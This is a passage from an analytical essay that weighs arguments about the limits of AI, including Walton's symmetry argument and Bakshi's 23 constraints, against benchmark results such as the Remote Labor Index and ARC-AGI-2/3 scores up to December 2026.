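But AI models don't have to start from nothing, because they can learn from human writing, which already reflects how people see and think. A child also learns from sights, sounds and touch, so the 10,000-fold gap in text doesn't measure the value of the genome alone. This argument is a good reason to expect AI to need more data or computation than a child, but it doesn't show that general intelligence is impossible for AI.

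### What Walton gains and loses

Bishop, Landgrebe and Smith, and Roli and colleagues all rely on a premise about minds, brains or living things. That premise doesn't follow from entropy or Kolmogorov complexity, and it follows from a theorem about computation only if people are exempt from the theorem. Without the premise, the limit applies to people too.

Walton accepts from the start that people, organisations and machines face the same limits, so the question about the brain is no objection to Walton's argument.

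Accepting the symmetry also makes the argument more practical. For centuries, societies have managed human error through appeals, audits, peer review and second opinions. If AI systems make mistakes for similar reasons, similar methods may help. This supports Walton's advice to assign someone to challenge a system's conclusions.

Limits that people and machines share can't show that machines are less capable than people, which is why one of Walton's reviewers could ask whether the argument was about AI at all. Walton's premise that machine learning rests on similarity doesn't separate machines from people either, because people also learn from similarities and AI agents can now run experiments. To show that an AI would handle the insurer's borderline claims worse than the staff do, Walton would need to give both the same claims and budget and compare their errors.

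## Comparing the predicted limits with what AI systems do

A fair comparison of the insurer's software and staff requires a task, a measure, a date, and a result that would count against the claim, all fixed in advance. "AI can't adapt to new kinds of fraud" specifies only a vague task. A testable version might be "Before 2028, no AI system that has seen 20 examples of a new kind of fraud will catch 80 percent of further cases while wrongly flagging fewer than 5 percent of honest claims." The insurer should give its staff the same 20 examples, because an AI's failure can't count against AGI if people fail too.

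A pass is stronger evidence against the claim than a fail is for it, because systems can fail for many reasons besides a limit. Suppose a system has a 5 percent chance of passing if the claim is true, perhaps because the new fraud resembles an old one, and a 50 percent chance if the claim is false. A pass then counts against the claim by 10 to 1, but a fail supports it by only 1.9 to 1 (0.95 ÷ 0.5).

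### Bakshi's 23 constraints

Unlike most critics, Bakshi states predictions in roughly this form. In a July 2026 paper, Bakshi argues that general intelligence has many separate requirements at different levels of description, and that progress at one level doesn't carry over to the others. On this view, neither a single design change nor larger models alone could produce AGI. Bakshi doesn't claim that AGI is impossible.

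The paper lists 23 requirements, which it calls constraints, in eight groups:

| Group | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Cognitive architecture | Representing concepts rather than surface patterns, selective attention, causal reasoning, curiosity |
| Identity and continuity | Lasting identity, a model of oneself, stable meanings |
| Learning and knowledge | Narrative reasoning, error correction, layered learning, cultural transmission |
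| Social systems | Social intelligence, structured disagreement |
| Institutional systems | Institutional intelligence, interpretation, systemic coherence |
| Economics and evolution | Evolutionary dynamics, incentive compatibility |
| Human foundations | Embodiment, emotion and valuation, forming one's own goals |
| Environment and context | Symbol grounding (connecting symbols to things in the world), planning over long periods |

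Bakshi drew up 30 candidate requirements for general intelligence from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, then merged the ones that overlapped, which left 23. Bakshi discusses only six of these in full and calls the other 17 provisional. Humans are also the only available example of general intelligence, so a trait such as having a body might be a fact about people rather than a requirement.

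The claim that progress doesn't carry over rests on an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor argued that because money can be coins, banknotes or entries in a bank's computer, no physical description covers all money, and so the laws of economics can't be translated into physics. Bakshi argues that the constraints are separate in the same way.

Even if they are, one change can affect several of them. For example, a better training method might improve both causal reasoning and the interpretation of contracts. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does, and Bakshi's predictions are an attempt to answer that question.

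### Where the five predictions stand

| Prediction | Result that would count against it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Progress in symbol grounding won't carry over to causal reasoning | Scores on the two correlate above 0.7 across at least ten model families within a year | Open |
| 2. Cultural transmission and institutional intelligence will rise and fall together more than either does with causal reasoning | Causal reasoning correlates with cultural transmission about as strongly | Open |
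| 3. No single advance will bring proportional gains in physical and abstract tasks | One model release improves both by amounts within a factor of two, using the same weights and no special training | Close to failing |
| 4. Training with incentive-compatible objectives will improve coordination between agents | A comparable model with ordinary training does as well in at least five evaluations | Open |
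| 5. No single innovation will bring gains on several constraints | One innovation improves three constraints on at least two levels, and two independent groups review the result | Open |

Recent results challenge the third prediction more than the others. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's November model scored 64.9 percent on a test of simulated robotics, up from 27.6 percent for the previous version. This cut the failure rate by 52 percent. The failure rate fell by 46 percent on a test of scientific research, which is well within a factor of two of the robotics figure, and by 25 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, which is just outside it. Whether the prediction holds therefore depends on which abstract test is used for the comparison and on whether Anthropic trained the model specifically for robotics.

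A release also combines many changes, so it can't show what a single advance did. The same problem affects the fifth prediction.

The first prediction is about the correlation between rankings. Suppose two tests rank ten model families in the same order, except that the top three on one test come fourth to sixth on the other and the next three move up. The correlation is 0.67, which doesn't refute the prediction. But even a correlation of 0.9 wouldn't show that progress in one ability carries over to the other, because a company with more computing power might improve both separately. It would be better to train a model further on grounding alone and then measure its causal reasoning. Bakshi recognises that shared training data can distort these comparisons.

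The condition for rejecting the second prediction is too easy to meet. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.8 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.95. A correlation of 0.5 with causal reasoning would fall inside that range, so it could count against Bakshi even if the prediction were true.

In the fourth prediction, incentive compatibility means that each participant does best by being honest. For example, in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, nobody gains by hiding what the item is worth to them. Five evaluations could easily miss a small benefit from training agents with incentive compatibility.

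Bakshi adds that each prediction applies to whatever benchmarks are current at the time. This is sensible when old tests become too easy, but it lets a defender of the predictions always wait for a harder test. Fixing the benchmark and a final date would prevent this.

### Measuring broad fitness

Walton's first question about AGI was how anyone could determine its fitness when no one can list all the tests it should pass. One answer is to test it on a sample of tasks. In October 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and count the projects in which a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good.

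At the time, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, or 6 of 240. Anthropic reports a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, or 99 projects. Its predecessor and the two other models in the comparison scored between 17.9 and 21.3 percent. With 240 projects, the margin of error on the new score is about 6 percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise. Claude Fable 5.2 still fails most of the projects, and the index leaves out work that depends on talking to the client, such as tutoring.

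Testing a sample of cases is a good way to measure average performance but a poor way to find rare, serious mistakes. If the insurer's software handled 240 claims without a serious mistake, its true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 1.25 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the insurer would need about 30,000 claims in a row without a serious mistake. Walton's doubt therefore holds for safety and reliability, but much less for general usefulness.

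Tests also become less useful once AI systems reach the top scores, because the scores no longer distinguish one strong system from another. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that this has been happening on many benchmarks. They recommend benchmark stitching, which links old tests to new ones through models that took both. Suppose model A gets 90 percent on an old test and model B gets 99 percent, so B's odds of success are 11 times A's. On a harder test, B gets 20 percent and model C gets 60 percent, so C's odds are 6 times B's. Multiplying the two ratios puts C's odds at 66 times A's on a combined scale, although A and C never took the same test.

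The calculation assumes that both tests measure the same ability, which Bakshi denies. If Bakshi is right, a single scale would hide the constraints on which a system has made no progress.

### Integration in teams of agents

Walton expected an AGI to combine many components with conflicting conventions. Some developers now combine AI agents into large teams, and Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand. Agents that all run on the same model share its conventions, so they should misread each other less often than the separately trained parts Walton had in mind. But they may also share its weaknesses, and an agent is unlikely to catch an error it would have made itself.

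*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several agents run on one language model. Each agent has its own workspace, where it writes and tests a program for solving a visual puzzle. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, a test made up of such puzzles.

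The refiner does roughly what Walton called challenge. But Frieder credits the score to many design and training choices together, so we can't tell how much the refiner contributed. The score does show that a team of agents can combine their work well on a task where each agent can test its own program.

Agents that serve different people can also harm the group even when none of them makes a mistake. Suppose ten farms share a well, and an extra load of water is worth £3 to the farm that takes it but costs each of the ten farms £1 by lowering the water level. An agent that serves one farm would take the water because its owner gains £2, while an agent that serves all ten would leave it because together they lose £7.

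More information wouldn't change what the separate agents do, because each already knows the harm that results. Villages and fishing fleets have the same problem. Bakshi's incentive compatibility constraint concerns problems like this, which Walton's questions about conventions don't cover.

### Adapting to unfamiliar puzzles and games

The ARC-AGI tests come closest to measuring what Walton called adaptiveness. François Chollet devised the original in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

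Bakshi uses these tests as evidence. OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, using a huge amount of computation. Scores fell sharply on a harder version released in March 2025. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24 percent. Bakshi calls this the paper's argument "in miniature", because success on one test didn't carry over to the next.

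*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25 percent on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in this year's competition, and that three other teams passed 85 percent. All the winning systems can run without an internet connection.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of possible actions, with no rules and no stated goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are new to the game. The best verified score on the games that ARC Prize keeps back rose from 0.51 percent in March to 7.78 percent in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Then it jumped:

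| Model | With only its own notes | With its earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | Not reported |

The September scores come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, and the December scores come from Faisal. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

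The two columns differ in what the model retains. In the standard test, it keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, the software around the model also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with these two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

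The models therefore failed earlier largely because they were missing information. A person who forgot every thought after each move would struggle too. But deciding what to write down is also a skill, and the left-hand column shows that some models are much better at it than others.

Successful systems also tend to build explicit models of the game. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote the rules of each game as short logical statements in its own shorthand. Zeng and colleagues had AI models write each game as a program, compare the program's predictions with what happened, and use it to plan. This method raised scores on the public games to about 99 percent without changing the AI models, and it is close to the symbolic model synthesis that Zenil said AI would need.

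Built-in assumptions help a system learn from few examples, as the theory of inductive bias suggests. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network that searches for the shortest rule that fits a puzzle, starting from patterns that people tend to notice. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. The best neural systems score far higher, but this program had no training data.

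### Learning that lasts

People keep learning throughout their lives, while a language model's weights usually stay fixed after release. Bakshi treats this as a gap in current systems. Bakshi accepts that AI agents can store and retrieve notes, but says a general intelligence would have to revise its own internal model as new evidence arrives.

The agents that Frieder entered in the ARC-AGI-3 competition show how much AI agents can achieve by keeping notes. While playing, they saved confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable code in files, which they could still read after their working memory had filled up. They scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard, and the model's weights were not trained on the test games.

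Notes even have an advantage over retraining, because adding a page to a file leaves the old skills intact. When a neural network trains on new data, it often gets worse at what it learned before, because the same weights serve many purposes. The insurer's engineers had a similar problem when retraining the photograph checker stopped payments to honest customers.

But the competition allowed nine hours for ARC-AGI-3, and a career lasts decades. Over months of work, an agent would have to find the right note among thousands, and some skills, such as judging whether a design looks good, are hard to write down. These results refute the claim that a model with fixed weights can't learn anything new, but they leave open whether notes alone could support the kind of learning people do over years.

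### The "growing chasm" and scarce feedback

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. AI systems now prove famous theorems, yet the best agent on the Remote Labor Index produces unacceptable work on more than half of the projects.

There is clearly a gap between AI performance on proofs and on freelance projects, but it is harder to tell whether the gap is growing. No common scale covers both kinds of work, and performance on freelance projects has improved, from 6 projects to 99 in about a year.

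One explanation is that open-ended tasks require a kind of intelligence that AI lacks. Another is that AI systems get too little feedback on them. Suppose a developer has £10,000 to spend on feedback. That buys a million automated tests at a penny each, or 200 expert reviews at £50 each. Each test result is worth up to 1 bit. If an expert's verdict matches what clients want 80 percent of the time, it is worth at most 0.28 bits, so the 200 reviews supply at most about 56 bits. That could be enough to choose one good method from millions, but if the reviews have to cover 100 kinds of work, each kind gets only about half a bit.

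Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. Bakshi cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning brought large gains on the kinds of task used in training, where the models got feedback, but these gains often vanished on other kinds.

ARC-AGI-3 games rarely give the player feedback on how well it is doing. But each screen can carry up to 16,384 bits (4,096 cells, with 4 bits for each cell's colour), and every action tests the player's idea of the rules. These observations can therefore make up for the scarce feedback. Logo design software doesn't provide similar information, because nothing on the screen shows whether a logo is ugly.

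Scarce feedback can't fully explain the gap, because people get little feedback too. An architect may see only a few dozen of their designs built in a career and still improve. If AI learned as much as people do from each piece of feedback, the scarcity would matter less. The gap therefore seems to come from scarce feedback combined with inefficient learning, and neither is a fixed limit on intelligence.

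An experiment could distinguish between the explanations. A developer could train a model on thousands of expert reviews of one kind of open-ended work, such as floor plans, and on none of another kind that it does equally badly, such as film editing. If a lack of feedback is the main problem, the floor plans should improve much faster than the film editing. If they hardly improved, the case for a deeper limit would be stronger.

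### Two mistakes in reading the results

A low benchmark score is evidence about the systems and settings tested, but it doesn't prove that later ones will also score poorly. In the middle of 2026, ARC Prize (2026) still described its games as easy for people but hard for "today's AI". Someone who concluded from July's score of 7.78 percent that language models can't learn by exploring would have been wrong by 3 September.

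The opposite mistake is to think that passing a benchmark refutes a theorem. Chen's score of 91.25 percent doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem. A 10 by 10 answer grid can be filled with ten colours in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, and a system can find the right one only because the puzzles follow rules that people find natural. If the puzzle makers had coloured the answers at random, Chen's system would have scored almost zero. GPT-6 Astra's success at the games doesn't contradict the data processing inequality either, because the model gained new information with every move.

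A benchmark result can refute the premise that connects a theorem to AI. For example, an argument might combine the theorem that observations alone don't reveal causes with the premise that AI systems only ever observe. The games show that this premise is false, but they don't refute the theorem.

The next chance to test such a premise is ARC-AGI-4. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. Anyone who believes that AI can't have new ideas can write down the highest score they expect it to reach by a given date, before the first results appear.
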